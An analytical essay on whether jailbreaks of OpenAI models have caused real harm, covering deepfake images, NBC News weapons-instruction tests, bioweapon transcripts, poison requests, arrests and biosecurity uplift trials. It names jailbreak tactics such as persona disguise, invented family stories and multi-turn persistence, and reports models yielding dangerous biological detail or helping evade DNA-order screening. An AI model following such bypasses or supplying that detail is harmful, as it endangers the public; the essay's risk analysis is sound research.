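There is much less public evidence about ChatGPT itself. In December 2025, WIRED found that users of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were turning photographs of fully clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, often without the women's consent (Mwende, 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*). *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (Shopifreaks, 2025) reports that some users used a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT to trade tips for getting round the safeguards, and that Reddit then banned the forum.

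They probably did not need the tips. WIRED's journalists got realistic bikini pictures from both companies' tools with simple prompts, according to Legal Service India. Where a simple prompt was enough, ChatGPT complied without a jailbreak. OpenAI forbids altering someone's likeness without consent, but the model cannot verify who is in a photograph or whether she agreed. A woman who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her could upload the same picture with the same request.

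A researcher at the security company Mindgard also got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexual images, according to Malwarebytes, but this was a test and the images did not show an identified real person.

The WIRED findings are good evidence that people made and shared such pictures. They don't show how many came from ChatGPT and how many from Gemini, or how widely the pictures spread. They also cover only still pictures, so they don't show whether people have misused Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in the same way.

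### What the bypass added

People who wanted fake nudes had easier options than bypassing OpenAI's models. *Millions of people are creating nude images of pretty much anyone* (2024) cites an October 2024 WIRED estimate that 50 Telegram chatbots had about 4 million users a month. Many of these bots would undress the person in a photograph in a couple of clicks. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that xAI's Grok produced up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour on one day in late December 2025, and complied with plain requests to show people in revealing clothes. At that rate, Grok might have made the "thousands" of images from Storm-2139's roughly two-month campaign in an hour or so.

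Bypassed OpenAI models were therefore probably a small part of the problem by volume, but some of the images might not have been made without them. The 4chan users had made a game of beating filters, and a tool without one would have spoiled it. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said they treated new restrictions as another obstacle to "defeat". If DALL-E's filters had held, some users would presumably have tried to beat another company's filters, but others might have lost interest. Designer was also free and required no technical skill, so it may have attracted people who would never have set up an image model on their own computer.

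Some of Storm-2139's users could have had similar motives. Others probably just wanted the pictures, and could have got them from a Telegram bot. A bot's image would have been about as bad for the woman in it, so stopping those users on Azure might not have spared her much harm.

| Case | OpenAI model used | ChatGPT itself used | Safeguard bypassed | Output used | Harm followed | Less harm without the model |
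|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Yes | No, Azure | Yes, allegedly | Yes, allegedly | Yes, extent unknown | Not shown |
| Taylor Swift images | Probably | No, according to OpenAI | Probably | Yes | Yes | Plausible, not shown |
| Bikini pictures | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, perhaps | Yes | Likely, extent unknown | Not shown |

In the two cases with the best evidence of a bypass, the images seem to have been made through Microsoft's products, so neither is good evidence that ChatGPT's own safeguards failed. But the model was OpenAI's in the first case and probably in the second, and the harm to the women pictured doesn't depend on which company's website produced the images.

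## Has anyone used ChatGPT towards a biological or poison weapon?

The clearest public case is that of a doctor in Gujarat who, according to Indian police, asked ChatGPT for advice while preparing an attack with ricin, a lethal toxin found in castor beans. Unlike a fake nude, an answer about a poison harms nobody until someone makes the poison and exposes a victim to it. Nobody has publicly linked a death or injury from a poison or pathogen to a jailbreak of ChatGPT, but there is much better evidence that its safeguards can fail on these subjects.

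### NBC News' tests

For NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), journalists tested one jailbreak on five OpenAI models. They asked a harmless question, added the jailbreak prompt, and then asked a question the model would normally refuse. They got hundreds of responses with instructions for explosives and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

| Model | How people could use it | Attempts that worked |
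|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free download | 97.2% (243 of 250) |
| o4-mini | Older option in ChatGPT | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT's fallback after a user reached the GPT-5 limit | 49% |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0% (0 of 20) |

NBC News doesn't report how many prompts the 93% and 49% are based on. The forbidden questions also covered subjects like bank fraud, so those percentages are not success rates for biology. The result for GPT-5 is encouraging, but 20 attempts are few. A jailbreak that worked 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about one test out of 20.

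GPT-5's refusals also protected ChatGPT less than it might seem. After ten messages in five hours, ChatGPT switched free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, on which the jailbreak worked about half the time.

The same prompt failed on the latest Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok models. This is only weak evidence that those models were safer, since a different prompt might have worked. In January 2026 the British broadcaster LBC found that Grok could be prompted to explain how to make ricin, according to Inc., an American business magazine.

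Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many individual steps seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. The jailbreak's 97% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often it produces a usable protocol. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in other jailbroken answers.

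Batalis's sample was small, and she judged the answers by reading them. A review of single answers also can't show how much the model would help a user who returned to it after a step failed. Seth Donoughe, director of AI at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told NBC News that making a biological weapon remains a major challenge, but that an expert with "infinite patience" is more useful than no expert.

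OpenAI replied that requests for help with mass harm break its rules and that it constantly refines its models. NBC News had sent OpenAI the findings after the company asked in August for reports of vulnerabilities, but the jailbreak apparently still worked on several of the models in October. OpenAI can fix the models it runs itself, but not the copies of its open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

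### The New York Times transcripts

In April 2026 the *New York Times* described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with it. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a republication of the *Times* article, an AI company had hired the Stanford microbiologist David Relman to test a chatbot before its release. In the most frightening conversation in the article, that chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and how to release it in a public transport system. A confidentiality agreement prevents Relman from naming the chatbot, so the conversation is not evidence about ChatGPT in particular.

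The other conversations came from several companies' models:

| Model | What it produced | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A model of pollen spreading over a city from high altitude | Did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm |
| ChatGPT, jailbroken by the *Times* | Details of a lethal virus | OpenAI regularly monitors for jailbreaks |
| Google's Gemini | Five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry, with estimated losses | Public information from an earlier model |
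| Google's Deep Research | 8,000 words on making a virus that once caused a pandemic | Newest models would refuse |
| Anthropic's Claude | A recipe for a new toxin that would sterilise rodents | Plausible text is very different from what someone needs to act |
| Unnamed model, before release | A plan to modify and release a pathogen | Added some safeguards, which Relman thought insufficient |

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, provided the pollen conversation. ChatGPT repeatedly warned him about the dangers and said it would not model the spread of seeds, pollen or spores, but then did. The article doesn't mention any trick that caused this, so the safeguard may have failed without a bypass, as sometimes happened in Hadley's experiment.

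OpenAI's response is most convincing for an untrained user, who would have nothing dangerous to release. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who reviewed the transcripts for the *Times*, was more concerned about skilled biologists. He said that experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus, and that logistical details like those in the balloon conversation could help them refine a plan.

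Esvelt sometimes disguises his questions by posing as a crime writer or an ethicist. More often he presents himself as a scientist interested in viruses, which is close to the truth, but a terrorist could type the same words.

In 2023 Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave him accurate instructions and told him which materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes for a White House meeting. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took them there, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. Nearly three years later, the *Times* tried a standard jailbreak, and ChatGPT discussed details of the same virus.

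The demonstration showed that someone could follow ChatGPT's instructions as far as obtaining the ingredients. But Esvelt already knew which instructions were correct. Someone without his training might have missed a mistake or not known what to ask next. Relman's experience partly counters this, because he said the chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He was more worried about experienced people using AI.

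The *Times* disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Esvelt wants AI companies to restrict more biological information. Neither fact makes the transcripts less real, but scientists who want stricter rules would naturally share their most alarming conversations, so the article can't show how often ChatGPT gives answers like these.

### Hundreds of users

On 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. The *Journal*'s sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they came in from that summer onwards.

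The users asked about making pathogens airborne, engineering a vaccine-resistant measles virus, and producing ricin, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons. That is unsurprising if they wanted something they could make, since a poison like ricin doesn't require building a virus.

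OpenAI employees said a high school biology student could have followed some of the answers. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of them "deadly accurate". Their judgment sounds more serious than Batalis's, but the two reviews covered different models, and a recipe for a simple poison is probably easier to get right than a protocol for a pathogen. Outsiders can't repeat the experts' review because the answers are not public.

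The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* that the exact number of cases is undisclosed and that not everyone who asked a dangerous question got the same level of detail. CybersecAsia says that hundreds asked and that the chatbot gave "detailed, workable answers", which could suggest that they all received one. Even 999 users would be fewer than one in 800,000 of the people using ChatGPT each week in October 2025, though OpenAI can count only the requests it detected.

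It is also unclear, according to 이, whether these people were preparing crimes or testing the chatbot. Pearl thinks the *Journal*'s report strongly implies that these were real uses and not official safety exercises. But real users can include unofficial testers. The NBC News journalists obtained hundreds of dangerous responses in the same period, and their requests could have looked much like a poisoner's to OpenAI.

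Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) says that a chatbot gave a user a detailed guide to making ricin, and that the user then expressed a wish to kill their parents. 이 describes what seems to be the same case, but says the user mentioned harming family while asking about the poison. The order matters because a threat made before the chatbot answered would have been an obvious reason to refuse, while without one a refusal would have had to depend on the subject alone.

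OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, which US law did not require. It told the *Journal* that it refers such requests to law enforcement when it judges them credible, real-world dangers. It also said that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests, that it tests them before release, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. The suspensions support the last claim, but suspended users still have any answers they already received. Because OpenAI didn't alert the police, the police had no opportunity to check what these people did next.

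### Did the users need a jailbreak?

The published accounts don't specify how many of the detailed answers followed a bypass and how many followed a plain request, but there is evidence of both. According to one account, some users got past the filters with invented family stories. Digi.no describes one who asked for a napalm recipe as a bedtime story of the kind their grandmother used to tell, though napalm is an incendiary weapon rather than a poison. Neither account mentions a cover story from the user who asked about ricin, so ChatGPT may have answered a plain request.

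The evidence doesn't support the claim that most of the users were jailbreakers, or that ChatGPT simply told anyone who asked. A user could also have got past the safeguards by persisting. According to 이, OpenAI found in its own checks that its filters might fail as a conversation went on, the same weakness it acknowledged in conversations about suicide. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the filters on major chatbots within five turns.

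GPT-5's training makes it harder to tell whether a user bypassed its safeguards or got an answer without needing to. Earlier models learned mainly to decide whether to refuse a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5* describes a different method, safe-completions, that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user seems malicious. Someone who asks how a toxin works should get a general explanation without enough detail to make the toxin, whether or not they claim to be a novelist.

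If this training works, lying about the purpose should help the user very little. A step-by-step recipe would then be a failure even if the user wanted it for a school project, because the detail is dangerous whoever receives it. Whether the user lied still matters for the five-part test, but an engineer trying to fix GPT-5 would probably learn more from the answer's content. According to 이, OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards against requests like the family stories.

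### The change to GPT-5's risk rating

According to The Decoder's summary of the *Journal*'s investigation, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.

OpenAI's public description of GPT-5 doesn't mention the downgrade. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' web pages, the page still had its original wording in September 2026. OpenAI says there that it lacks "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treats the model as having High capability as a precaution. This doesn't disprove the *Journal*'s report. The page describes a decision made at release, which OpenAI might not revise, and the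 internal rating could have measured something else, such as the risk that remained with safeguards in place.

OpenAI may have made the downgrade because it learned that GPT-5 was less useful to novices than it had feared, because it had improved its filters, or because it wanted the model to refuse less. The *Journal* reported that executives told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because that would block health researchers.

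Excessive refusals can hinder legitimate work. Earlier in 2026, according to Digi.no, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship because it refused questions containing the word "pathogen". But OpenAI also loses customers when its product refuses too much, so its executives had a commercial reason to argue against excessive refusals. The public evidence doesn't show which consideration drove the decision, or whether the lower rating led to any additional dangerous answers.

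### Arrests and accusations

At least three people have come to the attention of police after allegedly discussing a poisoning or a killing with ChatGPT. There may well be others, since a chatbot can be a minor detail in an investigation. The three cases differ a lot in how strongly they are connected to a toxin.

In the Gujarat case, police arrested a 35-year-old doctor in 2025 and accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to extract ricin from castor beans. A lead investigator told the *New York Times* that the doctor had sought advice on his preparations from ChatGPT and AI-assisted Google searches. *Inc.* says he planned to attack crowded areas in major cities, and cites an *Indian Express* report that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history.

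That history is fairly good evidence for the first part of the five-part test. The accounts don't mention a refusal, a disguise or a jailbreak. A doctor could plausibly have asked about ricin in medical terms without lying about his profession, though he would still have been hiding his purpose. He could also have made a building-block request, asking about something harmless such as how to process a plant oil, and received an answer.

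The doctor apparently got further than anyone else in this section, but he is accused of trying to extract the toxin, not of hurting anyone with it. Citing public reports, OpenAI said he had sought information that was already available online. That is plausible for a well-known toxin, but the defence would be more convincing if OpenAI had based it on its own record of the conversations. How much ChatGPT contributed also depends on the doctor's skills, since his medical training may have made technical instructions easier to follow, whatever their source. He was also using Google.

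Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer after ChatGPT's safety system flagged a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, according to an August 2026 report by Barić (2026), *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik*. Uçar (2026), in *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi!*, says that the man had told ChatGPT over two months about plans for the killing and for an attack, and that OpenAI informed the FBI. The web address of Barić's article includes the word "ricin", so a toxin may have been part of the plan, but that is weak evidence for calling this a ricin case.

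The case is better evidence of monitoring than of a jailbreak. The man typed his plans for two months, so he doesn't seem to have been hiding them from ChatGPT, although he could have disguised individual requests. According to Barić's headline, ChatGPT prevented the murder, a claim that needs as much caution as a claim that ChatGPT caused one. Reporting him was still clearly better than only closing his account, which is what OpenAI did with the users in the *Journal*'s investigation.

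The third case comes from a lawsuit. KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that James Gates of Charlotte, North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him, and that police investigated. If the allegation is true, a safeguard failed seriously, but that would not by itself show that she had to bypass the safeguard or that she ever gave him poison. Gates also has a reason to emphasize ChatGPT's role, since he is suing OpenAI.

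None of these three cases passes the five-part test for a jailbreak case. All three lack a bypass, and the harm is either absent or unproven. They do show that people who may have been serious about killing someone have used ChatGPT to discuss it.

### How much would a refusal have changed?

A firm refusal from ChatGPT might not have stopped a determined person who wanted to make a simple toxin. LBC got ricin instructions from Grok, and OpenAI's own open-weight models answered nearly every question in NBC News' tests. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke two Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot into explaining how to make biological weapons. Pearl argues that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models.

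However, a book can't help someone work out why an attempt failed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, told the *Journal* that terrorist groups with trained people and resources could use chatbots to analyse failed experiments and improve the next attempt. Former Boko Haram members described a very similar use of chatbots with explosives. There is no comparable public account of anyone using ChatGPT this way to make a toxin or a pathogen, and controlled experiments are a better guide to how much such help would matter.

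The closest public report from an AI company concerns Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted attempts to use one of its models for "malicious activity" that could support the development of biological weapons. The headline of Elgan (2026), *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, is stronger than Anthropic's statement, which describes activity far short of a finished weapon. The statement does make it more likely that some people who ask chatbots about these subjects intend harm.

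The absence of a known attack is only mildly reassuring, because biological attacks were rare before chatbots existed. The *Times* counts a few dozen since 1970, most of them fairly small. A total of 36 would mean about two every three years. Even if ChatGPT had doubled that rate on its release, there would have been only two or three extra attacks by December 2026, too few to distinguish from chance.

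## Does a more capable model make the same bypass more dangerous?

A jailbreak can only unlock what the model is able to do. People who got past GPT-4's refusals in 2023 often got poor answers anyway. Someone who gets past the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reaches a model that far outscores expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems. But OpenAI has also made its models harder to bypass. A simple product shows how these changes can pull against each other:

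$$\text{expected harm} = N \times b \times u \times H$$

Here $N$ is the number of serious attempts in a year, $b$ is the chance that someone making one gets past the safeguards, $u$ is how much the model's answer adds to their chance of success, and $H$ is the average harm if they succeed. Because $u$ is a difference between two probabilities, tripling a one-in-a-million chance adds only two in a million. $u$ also accounts for any ability the model loses when jailbroken.

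The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Old model | New model, large gains | New model, modest gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the bypass works | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Added chance of success | 0.1 points | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Expected deaths per year | 5 | 15 | 4 |

Bypasses work a tenth as often as before in both new models. In the model with large capability gains, uplift rises tenfold and severity threefold, so expected deaths triple despite the better safeguards. In the model with modest gains, uplift and severity together rise only eightfold, so expected deaths fall slightly. Expected deaths would stay the same if the combined rise were tenfold.

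The bypass rate has to be measured per person rather than per prompt, because people can try again. If each prompt has a 5% chance of working and the tries are independent, someone who makes 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Banning accounts quickly helps because it limits the number of tries. How much a jailbroken model adds to someone's ability to cause harm also depends on their alternatives, including other chatbots.

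The same average severity can describe very different risks. An average of 30 deaths per attack could mean 30 deaths every time, or one attack in 100,000 that kills three million people while the rest kill nobody. Biological attacks are closer to the second pattern, which is why many researchers worry about them despite the small number of past attacks. It is also why nobody can estimate $H$ well from experience. Researchers have made more progress on measuring uplift.

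### Tests on paper and on screen

OpenAI published an early uplift study in January 2024 that compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. The participants, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, answered questions about the steps involved in creating a biological threat, and graders scored the accuracy of their answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the true effect could have been zero. The study is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 was much weaker than today's models.

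The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures how well models solve practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and a model scores only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A question with four statements has 16 possible selections, so guessing rarely works. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

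Scores have risen since. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 21.6% for experts. The model's score comes from a version with the biology filters off and excludes questions it refused. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues, so their score probably understates what they can do at work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test but lower on two of SecureBio's other biology tests.

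A model's own score doesn't show how much it would help a beginner. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 could program, and the researchers assigned each of them to work either with the models or without them.

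The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from roughly 5% to 17%. The novices with AI still got most answers wrong, but they beat the experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also tried. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting the best out of them.

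Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. They were answering exam-style questions, which a model would often be right to answer, so the figure is better evidence that the safeguards leave a lot of useful biology unblocked than that participants often bypassed them.

### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as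 the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier public studies of this kind of work had involved ten people at most.

Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. They had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran with their safety classifiers off, so the trial comes close to measuring $u$ alone, as if the user had already bypassed the filters.

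Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the sequence, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of people succeeded at the core sequence without AI, that would be a gain of about two percentage points, with plausible values from a loss of two points to a gain of nine. Even a nine-point gain is much smaller than the rise from 18.8% to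 40.4% that the researchers had planned for.

AI did help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, except finishing the DNA assembly.

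Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

METR reports that the trial's result surprised most of the experts and skilled forecasters who had made predictions about it, and that several then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. That was reasonable given the evidence on 2025 models, but four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants would have had better models to choose from by the time Hong and colleagues published the results.

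### Why the models didn't help more

Beginners' clumsiness is the obvious explanation for the weak result, since a chatbot can't do the lab work for them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on DNA assembly because its first step, choosing the right fragments and a method for joining them, needs no manual skill.

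According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt. The original coding counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several fragments, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 made the right product, so the success rate at the bench was up to 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). The lower rate had looked like a failure of laboratory technique.

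The higher figure may overstate how well participants in general could do the bench work, since those who chose the right fragments were probably more capable overall. Still, the reanalysis makes it hard to attribute the result mainly to poor lab technique. The models often gave wrong advice on a problem they could in principle have solved from the data.

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. This suggests the same trial would find more uplift today, but how much more is uncertain because correcting the advice removes only one cause of failure.

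Other recent findings support this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. It also reports that AI agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation tasks. A beginner might not be able to follow accurate guidance, but these results make the 2025 trial a poor upper limit on how much a 2026 model can help.

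### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

Sceptics argue that the information in a jailbroken answer was already available, and that a lack of skill, equipment and materials stops people from using it. For example, a perfect protocol doesn't help someone who can't keep cells alive or buy the ingredients. If they are right, $u$ stays close to zero however good the answers become.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from working alongside a mentor, and that reading the entire internet is no substitute. The Active Site trial offers some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described by Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research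 but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The participants also had an easier task than an attacker would. Active Site supplied a working laboratory, the materials and next-day DNA sequencing. An attacker would have to buy equipment and obtain ingredients without alerting a supplier. They would also have to combine all the steps, which the participants didn't have to do, while working with something that could kill them.

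The usual reply is that a model does more than repeat public information, because it can select the relevant method from thousands of papers, explain it to a beginner and troubleshoot when something fails. In the trial, results differed across these three tasks. Selection went badly, since people with AI often ended up with the wrong DNA fragments. Explanation went better, at least in cell culture, where participants got usable step-by-step instructions and finished sooner. The evidence on troubleshooting is limited. Models do very well on written troubleshooting questions, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and people who used AI more were not clearly more successful.

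Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating laboratory skill as a single barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting within days under supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems.

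Most of those people had teachers, so the figures show that the skills are common, but not that someone could learn them alone. The trial is better evidence on that point. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture with no instruction in it, which the researchers had not expected. If beginners can learn the technique from videos, laboratory skill protects the public less than sceptics think, but AI also adds less to that part of the work.

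Trained biologists are a different worry because there are many of them and they already have the skills that novices lack, so a model's advice on planning could matter more to them. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise about a catastrophic biological scenario when they had AI, and 0.37 with only the internet. No plan was judged fully workable, and nobody tried to carry one out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes a related argument about AI agents that can run specialised biology software. These agents make the software easier for novices to use, but they could also help experts test many more designs and find more dangerous ones. That would raise both $H$ and $u$ in the product.

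Robots may eventually remove some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and fixed some of the breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. A novice could not yet use AutoDNA to avoid learning laboratory skills.

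I would put the sceptics ahead on the models of 2025, and on materials their argument still stands.

 Their claim that better answers would make no difference is weaker, because wrong answers were part of what held the participants back.

### When OpenAI began to treat its models as High

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets capability levels that require stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process without a person. The framework's baseline for judging a model's help is the tools people had in 2021. The five-part test is stricter because its baseline is what the person could have done with whatever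 was available at the time, including other chatbots.

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected some of its next models to reach the High level. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was increasing its safety testing because the models might enable people with no scientific background to create dangerous agents. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first model the company treated as High in biology. GPT-5 followed in August.

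Both decisions were precautions, taken without clear evidence that the models could give a novice that much help. The Active Site trial, which was running at the time, did not produce that evidence.

In late 2026, OpenAI still rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, High in biology and chemistry, and it rated both Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September statement on the earlier GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating, is about cybersecurity, so it isn't evidence of a similar jump in biology.

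A model can improve a great deal and still be rated High, so its uplift can change while its rating stays the same. OpenAI now runs separate tests for the Critical level in biology, and some of its other new tests measure abilities well beyond helping a beginner. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments and another in which it carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms.

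### Have bypasses become harder to find?

The evidence that safeguards have improved is fairly strong. The jailbreak that NBC News tested usually worked on o4-mini but never on GPT-5, and OpenAI's biology classifiers can now block an answer even when the model doesn't refuse.

The clearest recent measurement comes from cybersecurity jailbreak tests in which, OpenAI reports, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. These tests can't show whether biology jailbreaks became harder by the same amount. If they did, a fivefold rise in uplift and severity combined would cancel out the gain.

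In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported that its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on many harmful questions) for biological misuse on one model. On another model, released six months later, they took more than seven hours. Despite this large improvement, the institute found such jailbreaks in every system it tested. Forty times as much effort also doesn't make a bypass forty times less likely, because seven hours would discourage almost anyone who is merely curious, but someone prepared to spend months on a weapon could easily spend a day looking for a jailbreak. Such a person may lack the testers' expertise, though, and could lose their account before finding one.

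OpenAI also pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. It launched a $25,000 biology bug bounty alongside GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Agentic Phenomenology's newsletter *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026). A bounty is a sensible way to find bypasses before criminals do, but we can infer little from it about how many remain. The number of people who tried and failed would be more informative.

Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With the biology classifiers off, earlier models refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and gave advice that might have worked on the dangerous one too.

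SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI on 30 October, and by 6 November SecureBio had an updated version that refused every request. The public was probably never exposed, because versions with the full safeguards had always blocked the requests. But for a time that protection depended almost entirely on the classifiers, and anyone who got past them would have faced very few refusals from the model. The model's help could have been useful, since the version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task.

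Filters can also fail almost completely, as Anthropic's did against the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues studied. OpenAI's filters may be better or worse. For someone with such an attack, $b$ is close to one, so the danger depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

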